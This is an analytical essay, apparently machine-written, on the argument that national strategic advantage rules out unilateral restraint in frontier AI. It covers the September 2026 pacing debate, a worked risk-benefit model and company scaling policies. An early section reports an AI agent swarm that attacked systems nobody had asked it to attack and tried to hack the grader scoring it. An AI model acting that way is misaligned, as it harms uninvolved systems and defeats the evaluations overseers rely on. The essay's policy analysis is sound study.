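# National strategic advantage as an argument against unilateral restraint in frontier AI

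## What the argument says and where it is used

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, do that work, and the heads of several have warned that it could end in catastrophe. A country that took the warnings seriously might slow, limit or stop the work. A common reason for refusing is the strategic-advantage argument, which is that a country should not hold back on its own, because a rival would gain decisive economic or military power. Politicians, executives and commentators use this argument, including some who also give the warnings.

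### The exchange of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei heads Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. His first reason was that AI systems were doing a growing part of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that this could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason was a recent incident involving two other AI companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months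 a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

The main catastrophic risks at issue are that developers could lose control of AI systems whose goals differ from the intended ones, or that people could use the systems for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some researchers have warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

Amodei's competitors Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly said they agreed with him, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks, as Gupta reported in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (2026).

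President Donald Trump disagreed. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said that week, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, and he called the executives' fears a hoax. On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, with serious consequences for national security. But he did not object to companies slowing down voluntarily, and he favoured independent auditors, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

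*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who saw the debate as a disagreement about method. They held that the executives and the politicians both wanted to contain China and keep American technology on top. Amodei's request for tighter controls on chip exports to China also gave some support to this reading.

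European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). Germany's digital ministry called a stop unrealistic because Europe needs digital sovereignty (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, 2026). French finance minister Roland Lescure said he could see the self-interest of leaders who wanted everyone behind them to slow down.

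Johnson and the German ministry were rejecting a halt, which Amodei had not proposed. Amodei writes that pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He says it does not mean halting model training or technical progress. But the strategic-advantage argument still applies to any slowdown long enough for a rival to catch up, just as it does to a halt.

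### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI decides national power: the country that leads in it will lead economically and militarily.
2. A country that held back on frontier AI would lose its lead.
3. Its rivals would not hold back too.
4. A rival's lead would be worse for the country than the added danger of going on.
5. Nothing else would protect the country as well as staying ahead.

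Conclusion: the country should not hold back on frontier AI alone.

In public debate, people mostly use a shortened version of the argument. Trump's four words amount to premise 1, and his listeners have to supply the rest. AI companies have said much the same at greater length. In a statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic compared the AI systems it expected within a few years to a new state full of highly intelligent people, and urged democracies to lead in AI so that authoritarian countries could not use it to gain global military dominance.

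People who accept premise 1 mean different things by winning. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a defence of Trump's position, describes two ways to win. A country can produce the open-weight model (one that anyone may download and modify) on which the rest of the world builds, or it can be first to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would damage both prospects. These are quite different prizes: influence over other people's technology, where by Leavy's own account China already leads, and a single system of enormous power. On the critics' side, Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that a lead matters only if it is in a particular capability and is large and lasting enough to change what one country can do to another.

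Premise 2 depends on how much a country holds back. Amodei accepts it only if democracies slow down by more than the lead that American companies hold over Chinese projects, according to Bauschard's account of his essay. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. Europeans need a different version of the premise because Europe has no lead to lose. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told Loeve and colleagues that the debate was irrelevant to European firms, which first had to catch up. For these firms, restraint would widen the gap and prolong their dependence on American models.

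Premise 3 is a prediction about how others will act, and people in both the United States and China make it. Amodei told an American broadcaster that the hardest dilemma in his proposal was what to do if China chose not to slow down. In the *Global Times* article, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua made a similar prediction about American firms, saying that they all want others to slow down while they keep going. If both governments believe this of each other, each has a reason not to slow down, and the premise may come true even though neither wanted a race.

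Amodei's September essay makes the fullest case for premise 4, in a passage that Bauschard quotes. Amodei agrees with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. He argues that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the same risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent. American restraint would then move the danger abroad without removing it. If those projects did keep control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic adds the political argument that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. For unilateral restraint to be justified, all this would have to be outweighed by the danger that a country adds by continuing while others continue, which may be much smaller than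 the total danger from AI.

People seldom state premise 5, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A government could accept the other premises and still slow down if export controls, better defences or military deterrence protected it well enough. Amodei's own programme gives some reason to doubt premise 5. He wants the United States to pace its development and to keep advanced chips from China. The second policy supports the first, because a country that holds its rival back gains time to work on safety.

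So the argument mixes factual questions with a value judgement. The factual questions, which may be hard to settle, are what AI does for national power, what a country would lose by slowing down, and how Beijing would respond. Deciding whether a Chinese lead is worse than a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe also requires a judgement about which outcome a country should fear more, so two people who agree on every fact could still disagree.

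### Who holds back, and with whom

Unilateral restraint means slowing, limiting or stopping an activity without any assurance that rivals will do the same. Under agreed restraint, rivals accept limits together and have some way of checking that each complies. Either a company or a state can restrain itself unilaterally, and participants in the September debate often did not distinguish between the two cases.

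A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to its competitors. If those competitors are in the same country, the country may lose nothing, so Johnson could oppose a moratorium and still tell companies to slow down if they wished. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, made the same point more sharply. Garekar quotes him telling the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and suggesting that fear of lawsuits motivated the proposal as much as altruism did.

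Altman, Musk and Amodei all said they wanted to slow down, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated support. If all of their companies did so, the American lead would shrink about as much as under a law with the same limits. Anyone who thinks the law would give China the advantage should therefore object to the voluntary version as well. Someone who opposes only the law could answer that companies can drop a voluntary limit within days of bad news from Beijing, while Congress may take months to repeal a statute. That is a fair point about flexibility, but anyone who makes it concedes that some slowing is acceptable.

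The companies doubt that they can do much separately. They compete with one another, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public when they called for a slowdown, though OpenAI put its sale off. Amodei's plan therefore has three steps. Anthropic commits by itself to give outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The strategic-advantage argument applies to the second step, which the companies would take together but which is unilateral for the United States because China takes no part in it. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had already argued in July that no company or country could slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier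 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The US government has restrained particular models while refusing a general slowdown. In June 2026 the White House used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. At the end of September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

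### A comparison from biology

Biologists and governments have argued for longer over a similar problem in gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Scientists who do this work hope to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines against them. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape from the laboratory, or that someone could copy the work to make a weapon. In a risk-benefit review, experts or officials weigh the expected knowledge against these dangers, ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same question, and may refuse approval or attach conditions. As in AI, a few laboratories deliberately make something dangerous, partly to learn how to defend against it, and one accident could harm people all over the world who never accepted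 the risk. A laboratory abroad could also carry on if one at home stopped. But a vaccine developed in one country can protect people in every other, while a reviewer who counts a lead in AI as a benefit is counting something that is valuable to its holder because the rival does not have it.

### What the conclusion leaves open

The conclusion is only about acting alone. Someone can accept all five premises and still want the United States and China to limit frontier AI together, since neither would then give the other a lead. Amodei's essay suggests a joint "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement for the United States and its adversaries, though he ranks it among the hardest agreements to reach. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his claim that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make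 the work much safer. Amodei compares the limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. Johnson rejected the idea of an international agency but expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to make commitments to each other on AI. Soon after meeting Xi, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), even though the two governments had taken steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. Defending that refusal requires a further claim, for instance that China would cheat and nobody could catch it. The strategic-advantage argument does not contain such a claim, because premise 3 is only about what rivals do when nothing binds them.

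Accepting the argument also does not require denying the danger. Premise 4 weighs a rival's lead against an added risk of catastrophe, which only makes sense if the risk is real. When Trump calls the fears a hoax, he is making a separate and simpler case, in which there is little to weigh. Amodei accepts both the argument and the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build it first, but he also proposes legal limits on how fast companies may use new models to build better ones.

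It is harder to say how much slowing the conclusion allows. Read strictly, the argument rules out only restraint that would lose the lead, so a country could slow down considerably if it were well ahead, but hardly at all if its lead were small. Lifland (2026) grants much of the argument in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to Amodei from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland still recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland shares Amodei's aim of not falling behind, but they disagree about how long it will take to make very powerful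 AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, and therefore thinks that a deal with Beijing is probably necessary.

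## How national advantage changes the weighing of risk and benefit

A regulator reviewing a dangerous technology ordinarily compares the good it may do with the harm it may do. A foreign rival changes that comparison in three ways. First, being ahead of the rival becomes a benefit, in addition to the medicines and products the technology brings. Second, the country can attribute less harm to its own work, because the rival would do similar work anyway. Third, holding back is no longer the safe option, since it may leave the country vulnerable to the rival. Speakers usually treat these effects as one, but they rest on different evidence, and the second can change the decision even if being ahead is worth nothing.

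### A test for holding back

Suppose a country has to decide whether to proceed with frontier AI or to hold back while its rival continues. Five quantities matter:

- *L* is the loss in a catastrophe.
- *p*₁ is the probability of a catastrophe if the country proceeds.
- *p*₀ is the probability if the country holds back and the rival continues.
- *b* is the ordinary benefit that the country loses by holding back, such as better medicine and higher productivity.
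- *s* is the strategic stake, the difference in value for the country between leading the rival and trailing it.

By proceeding, the country accepts an expected loss of *p*₁*L*. By holding back, it accepts an expected loss of *p*₀*L* and also goes without *b* and *s*. So it should proceed if

*b* + *s* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L*.

The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the added risk. The table applies the test with *L* = 1000 and *b* = 20. All the numbers are invented.

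| Situation | Risk if the country proceeds | Risk if it holds back | *s* | Given up by holding back | Expected loss avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 6% | 0% | 0 | 20 | 60 | Hold back |
| A rival continues, but a lead is worth nothing | 6% | 5% | 0 | 20 | 10 | Proceed |
| A rival continues, and a lead is valuable | 6% | 5% | 30 | 50 | 10 | Proceed |
| Racing makes both sides careless | 9% | 2% | 30 | 50 | 70 | Hold back |
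| Both hold back by agreement | 6% | 1% | drops out | 20 | 50 | Hold back together |

The verdict first changes from holding back to entering in the second row, where the country gains nothing from leading, and only because the rival would create most of the danger anyway. Adding a stake of 30 widens the margin in favor of entering but doesn't change the decision. In the fourth row, the verdict returns to holding back because the country's entry makes the rival hurry, while a rival without competition takes more care. Under an agreement, the two countries keep their relative position, so each gives up only the ordinary benefit.

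The test is a simplification because it puts the whole of *s* on the left, as if holding back were certain to turn a lead into a deficit. If holding back raised the chance of trailing by only 20 percentage points, a fifth of *s* would belong there. A country with a long lead can therefore accept some restraint even if the stake is large. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter article written when GPT-4 was the leading model, similarly argued that the American lead over China looked large enough to allow safety rules, even ones that slowed innovation.

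The test also counts the benefits in full whether or not a catastrophe follows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, corrects for this by multiplying the stake by the chance of surviving to enjoy it. The correction is small when the risks are a few per cent, but it matters more in Gan's illustrative scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year. Proceeding therefore adds 51 percentage points of risk, compared with one point in the table's second row. Even without the correction, the stake would have to exceed 490 to justify proceeding, given the table's *L* and *b*.

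### "They will build it anyway"

The argument that others will do the work anyway is much older than frontier AI. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish version of an essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, a scientist takes up work on chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College summary for an ethics course, says Glover holds that only the consequences of an act decide whether it is right. On that view the scientist has a real argument, but he has to show that his work makes no difference, which in terms of the test means that *p*₁ must be close to *p*₀.

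Whether it is close depends on how the two countries' risks combine. The second row of the table fits a world in which whoever builds superintelligence first determines what happens to everyone, so that one country's dangerous project largely replaces another's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption in its model of the race but lists it as a limitation, because the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If each project could cause a catastrophe by itself, a second project would add nearly its whole risk to the first. Independent risks of 6% and 5% combine to 10.7%, so the project with the 6% risk adds 5.7 percentage points. Restraint then avoids an expected loss of 57, which is more than the 50 that the country gives up even with the strategic stake included.

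How much risk a second country's model adds probably depends on the danger. An attacker who can already use one country's model to design a weapon gains little from a second model of the same ability, so the argument against unilateral restraint can be quite strong for misuse. It is weaker for loss of control, because every training run may produce a system with its own faults.

The argument also applies to the benefits. If a rival would bring the danger anyway, it would probably bring some of the new medicines too, and the country that held back could buy them. If half of the ordinary benefit in the example would come from abroad, *b* falls from 20 to 10, and the second row becomes a tie.

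Another difficulty is that both countries can make the argument at once. Suppose each finds that holding back alone would lower the risk from 6% to 5%, and so considers itself responsible for one percentage point. If both held back, the risk would fall by five points, to 1%. Neither country counts the other three points, even though the two create that risk together. Each may have calculated the effect of holding back alone correctly, but left out the option of both holding back.

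AI companies reason the same way about their competitors, and some have written rules for it. In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, it has made many of its stronger safety measures depend on what others do. It may also justify going ahead partly by "marginal risk analysis", which means arguing that its systems look less risky given the dangers that other companies' systems pose anyway.

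This gives a company a motive to find that its own contribution to the risk is small. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, noticed that motive in Anthropic's earlier policy, which promised a pause but allowed an exception if competitors took fewer precautions. They thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and argue, perhaps wrongly, that the marginal risk was low. Dropping the promise does not remove the motive, but Anthropic has put some checks on it. The company has committed to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is limited. It must also compare its safeguards with those of its competitors. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints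 directors. Otherwise, it needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer.

OpenAI set similar conditions in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition limits the argument a good deal, because a company that honestly found a large added risk could not use a competitor's recklessness as an excuse.

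Anthropic's policy also covers the opposite case, in which the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. The company promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This follows from the test, because when nobody is close behind, *p*₀ is low and the leader has to count nearly the whole risk as its own. A government that applied the same reasoning consistently would also be most cautious when it was furthest ahead.

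### When holding back becomes the danger

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave an unusually plain official statement of the third effect. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, sent senior Pentagon leaders a memorandum on AI strategy in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its designers and users intend. Hegseth treated delay, which is the cautious course in an ordinary safety review, as the larger risk.

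Hegseth's subject was how fast the armed forces adopt AI, not how fast companies train more powerful models. He wanted the forces to have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The sentence shows how the third effect can lead people to decide a question before comparing the risks, though not that he would accept a given chance of losing control of a superintelligence. He estimated neither risk, but told his staff to accept the conclusion and to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war".

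An army that tests a new weapon for years may have to fight without it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, quotes Hegseth as wanting to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", which means buying equipment faster, with more waste and failures, so that soldiers are better prepared. The Council agrees that falling behind is now a far greater danger than overspending, but adds that reforms will fail if they undermine testing. Accepting more acquisition risk makes sense when faults show up in time for the army to withdraw the equipment. The same reasoning applies poorly to a loss of control over frontier AI, which might be irreversible and would also harm people in countries that had no part in the decision.

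The same shift happens when people count a rival's success among the risks of the technology itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance in AI the "single greatest risk" that AI poses. Describing the strategic stake as a risk is reasonable, since avoiding a loss is worth as much as an equal gain. A country can therefore count *s* either as a benefit of leading or as a danger of trailing, but not as both. Someone who lists American leadership among the benefits of continuing and Chinese leadership among the dangers of stopping has counted the same difference twice.

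Restraint could also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to national power. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do its safety research. If so, *p*₀ is higher than *p*₁, the added risk is negative, and the country or company should proceed even if it gains nothing else. But this argument holds only if the careful developer's research or example reduces the danger across the whole field by more than its own models and its pressure on competitors increase it. Showing that others will continue is not enough. In the fourth row of the table, taking part adds more danger than it removes because it makes everyone hurry.

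Many governments have concluded more generally from the danger of falling behind that dismantling safety oversight makes a country more secure, because it will then dominate AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems but argues that they call for stronger regulation. The test does not settle which view is right, because not every safety rule makes a country lose its lead. A rule that causes no delay leaves *s* unchanged, so the stake gives no reason to remove it.

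### The value of being ahead

The strategic stake is largely a positional benefit: it comes from being ahead of someone else, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose leading is worth 15 to either country and trailing is worth −15. Each country then has a stake of 30, the difference between the two, as in the table. But the two countries' values sum to zero whichever one leads. Someone who weighed all countries' interests equally would therefore drop *s* and weigh only the ordinary benefits against the risk of catastrophe.

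Some of the stake remains after this addition if which country leads matters to people everywhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that it is morally right. On a view that gives weight to people in all countries, the moral claim requires that the world be much better off if that nation wins. An American might argue, for example, that a liberal democracy is less likely than an authoritarian state to abuse overwhelming power. If American leadership would make the rest of the world better off by 10, the global sum should use 10, while Washington's own calculation would still use 30.

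A government can reply that its job is to protect its own citizens, and that it has no duty to subtract a rival's losses from their gains. That is fair for a national decision, and the test takes the national point of view. But even a purely self-interested government has reason to care that the stake is positional. Its rival has a stake too, and so has the same reason to keep going. If both stop together, neither gives up any of its stake, which is why *s* drops out of the last row of the table. This holds only if the agreement preserves their relative position. A leader that expected its lead to grow would lose something by freezing it, and either country would lose a great deal if the other cheated successfully.

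For a country deciding alone, the larger problem is how to estimate *s* at all. Politicians describe the stake very broadly. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally", and Vice President JD Vance, who feared that a pause might leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. The first loss could mean a few per cent of national income and the second is the end of self-government, so a speaker who uses one figure to cover both can make it as large as they like.

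Rearranging the test gives the largest added risk that a country should accept, which is (*b* + *s*)/*L*. In the example, this is five percentage points with a stake of 30 and fifty with a stake of 480. A large enough *s* outweighs any finite estimate of the catastrophe, and the formula sets no upper limit on *s*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them. They would not need to value the lead very highly to do so, since in the example any stake above 80 justifies ten points of added risk, and 80 is less than a tenth of the loss in a catastrophe.

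If the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country, trailing a rival can hardly be worse, so one could cap the stake *s* at *L*. Some people would reject this cap because they think permanent tyranny is worse than death. The cap is also too high to help much, since a stake of half of *L* would still justify an enormous gamble. Modellers have to set limits by assumption. Roussel and colleagues cap the advantage of winning at the value of a safe victory but let the cost of losing control grow without limit, which is partly why a pause can be rational in their model. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and strategic control, and uses illustrative ones.

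Critics of the race can exploit the same weakness by counting all future generations in *L*, which can make the loss so large that the smallest added risk outweighs any stake. The probabilities are uncertain too, since nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind. Anyone who rejected the strategic stake because it hasn't been measured would have to reject most of the case for restraint too.

Supporters of the strategic-advantage argument can therefore say that a stake may be real and very large even if nobody can measure it. Countries spend heavily on defence without putting a price on not being conquered. Leaving *s* out because it is hard to estimate amounts to setting it at zero, which is surely wrong if AI matters to military power at all. Even Arbel and Tokson, who think the benefits of a lead are small and temporary, say that a lead is worth having. They object to treating a marginal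 benefit as a "categorical imperative" that rules out the cost-benefit analysis governments apply to drugs, cars and power stations.

Both points can be right. A large and uncertain stake belongs in the comparison, but the uncertainty is no reason to stop comparing. Without an agreed figure for *s*, a government can still ask how large the stake would have to be to change its decision. In the table's second row, the stake makes no difference, because the country should proceed even if it is zero. In the fourth row, the stake would have to exceed 50, which is two and a half times the whole ordinary benefit of the technology and a twentieth of the loss in a catastrophe. To judge whether a lead in AI is worth that much, people would need to know how long the lead would last and what its holder could do with it.

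## Whether frontier AI decides national power

When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he could mean three things. He could mean only that AI matters for national power, as electricity did. He could mean that leading at the frontier gives a country an advantage over one whose models are somewhat worse. Or he could mean that even a short lead may turn into permanent dominance.

The strategic-advantage argument assumes that restraint at the frontier weakens a country, which is true only if being ahead there matters in itself. AI could be important without this being true. Countries that did not invent the electric generator still built electric factories, and a country that stopped training more powerful models could go on using the ones it had. The argument does not require a lead to be permanent, but much of its force comes from the possibility that it could be. A country that can win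 back a lost lead is weaker for only a few years, whereas one that can never catch up may lose its independence, which makes even a brief slowdown look reckless.

### How months of lead could become years

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called dominance through AI a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for a reading group, defines this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom noted that the leading projects in earlier technologies had usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He thought such a gap could matter far more in AI, because progress might speed up sharply as a project neared superintelligence. A project that began to accelerate just after the leader could still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence.

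*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, explains how the acceleration might happen. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, starts from the trend that each year researchers find ways to get the same performance from about a third of the computing power. Once AI can do an AI researcher's job, a company could run perhaps 100 million copies of it, compared with the few hundred human researchers at a leading company. He assumes that this roughly million-fold increase in research effort would make progress only ten times faster, so that a decade of progress would take one year and make models 100,000 times more efficient.

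At the ordinary pace of algorithmic progress, a country six months ahead has algorithms about 1.8 times as efficient as its rival's. At ten times that pace, six months bring five years' worth of ordinary progress, and the leader's algorithms are about 300 times as efficient. The rival is still only six months behind, though, and if it follows the same path and progress then levels off, it catches up half a year later. Such a lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the rival, or if progress keeps accelerating.

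Whether progress would accelerate depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find. Aschenbrenner accepts that they do become harder to find, but points out that a company that makes its AI 100 times more efficient can run 100 times as many automated researchers on the same chips. He estimates that the last 100-fold gain took at most a tenfold increase in research staff, so the extra AI researchers would be more than enough to produce the next one. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought also describes the possibility that better software alone could make AI dramatically more capable on existing hardware.

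Aschenbrenner's estimate counts researchers, but companies' computing power also grew enormously over the same years and probably accounts for some of the progress. He calls the shortage of computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck. James Bradbury objected to him that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on other problems and did not know the companies' methods, and that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. He may be right, but this is a guess about how well automated researchers would choose their experiments.

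Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. This roughly fits the more cautious of Aschenbrenner's schedules, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, at least threefold a year later, and at least tenfold by 2028 or 2029. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the speed of research. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company could automate nearly all its programming and still improve its models only a little faster.

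### What a leader could do with its lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but he puts the coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and a few months might be enough if AI research accelerated very quickly.

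He expects such a lead to overcome even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

The Gulf War is good evidence that much better weapons win battles. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a lead in AI produces better weapons, because the coalition had spent decades building and testing its equipment. A superintelligent designer could greatly shorten the design work, but somebody would still have to build the factories, and Aschenbrenner himself allows that robotics might add a few years. By then a rival that started a year or two late might have similar designs. Hacking needs no factories, which is why he suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's forces without any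 new weapons.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, and they doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise them. An attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying all of them, since a few surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's largest cities.

The early nuclear age is a closer comparison, because the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In the discussion below Grace's summary, one reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The United States never tried this, so a country may hold a very large lead without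 turning it into dominance. Arbel and Tokson argue that an American lead in AI could last only if the United States conquered China, destroyed its ability to do AI research, or threatened it with annihilation. They think politicians who mean this when they talk about winning should tell the public.

Aschenbrenner hopes for a gentler outcome. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on dangerous technology. China would agree because the American lead left it no better choice, so this plan also depends on a large lead.

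Bostrom asked whether a single project could dominate the world, and the answer may differ for a country. In a guest section of Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought this unlikely, because new technologies usually spread before one small group gains so much from them. His objection is much weaker against a large country. A country that produced a quarter of the world's output would equal all the others combined if its output tripled and theirs stayed the same.

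A country is less unified than a single AI project. Grace notes that AI systems could be far more capable than humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if many different owners controlled them. Several competing American companies build frontier models. Their lead would become a national advantage only if the government could direct how they used the models, or at least buy what they produced.

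Amodei believes that AI will probably become the main source of national military and economic power. He adapts Anthropic's comparison of AI to a country of geniuses, imagining 100 million of them, of whom 10 million could work on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture, and so on. A country three years behind might then be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

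His main present-day evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He says it proves beyond doubt that AI models are now strategically important to nations. Anthropic benefits when people believe its products are powerful, but the White House banned two of its models in June, which suggests that officials also took the danger seriously.

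Mythos Preview supports the claim that leading at the frontier matters, at least in cyber conflict. The first country with such a model can look for flaws in a rival's systems while repairing its own. This advantage shrinks once the rival gets a similar model and starts repairing its systems too, so it is a reason to value a lead of months but only weak evidence that a lead would bring permanent dominance.

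### Power through adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the focus on the frontier is misplaced. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies like electricity, which are useful in almost every industry, shift power between countries by spreading through whole economies over decades. He also argues that the country that makes the first breakthrough often gains less than the one that uses it most widely.

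Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. He argues that Britain rose in the first because it had many skilled mechanics who could bring iron machinery into one trade after another. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, then the most advanced industry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes its failure to do so to the wider use of computers in American industry, which could draw on far more trained software engineers.

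He applies the same reasoning to AI. In Good Authority's podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he argued that the contest with China is less about innovation than implementation. In a *South China Morning Post* interview, reposted by the blog climateerinvest as *China vs. USA* (2026), he said that a "diffusion marathon" over decades would decide it. If he is right, a pause in training new models would do little to weaken a country, as long as its businesses kept adopting existing ones. A rule that made AI harder to use in hospitals or factories could weaken it much more.

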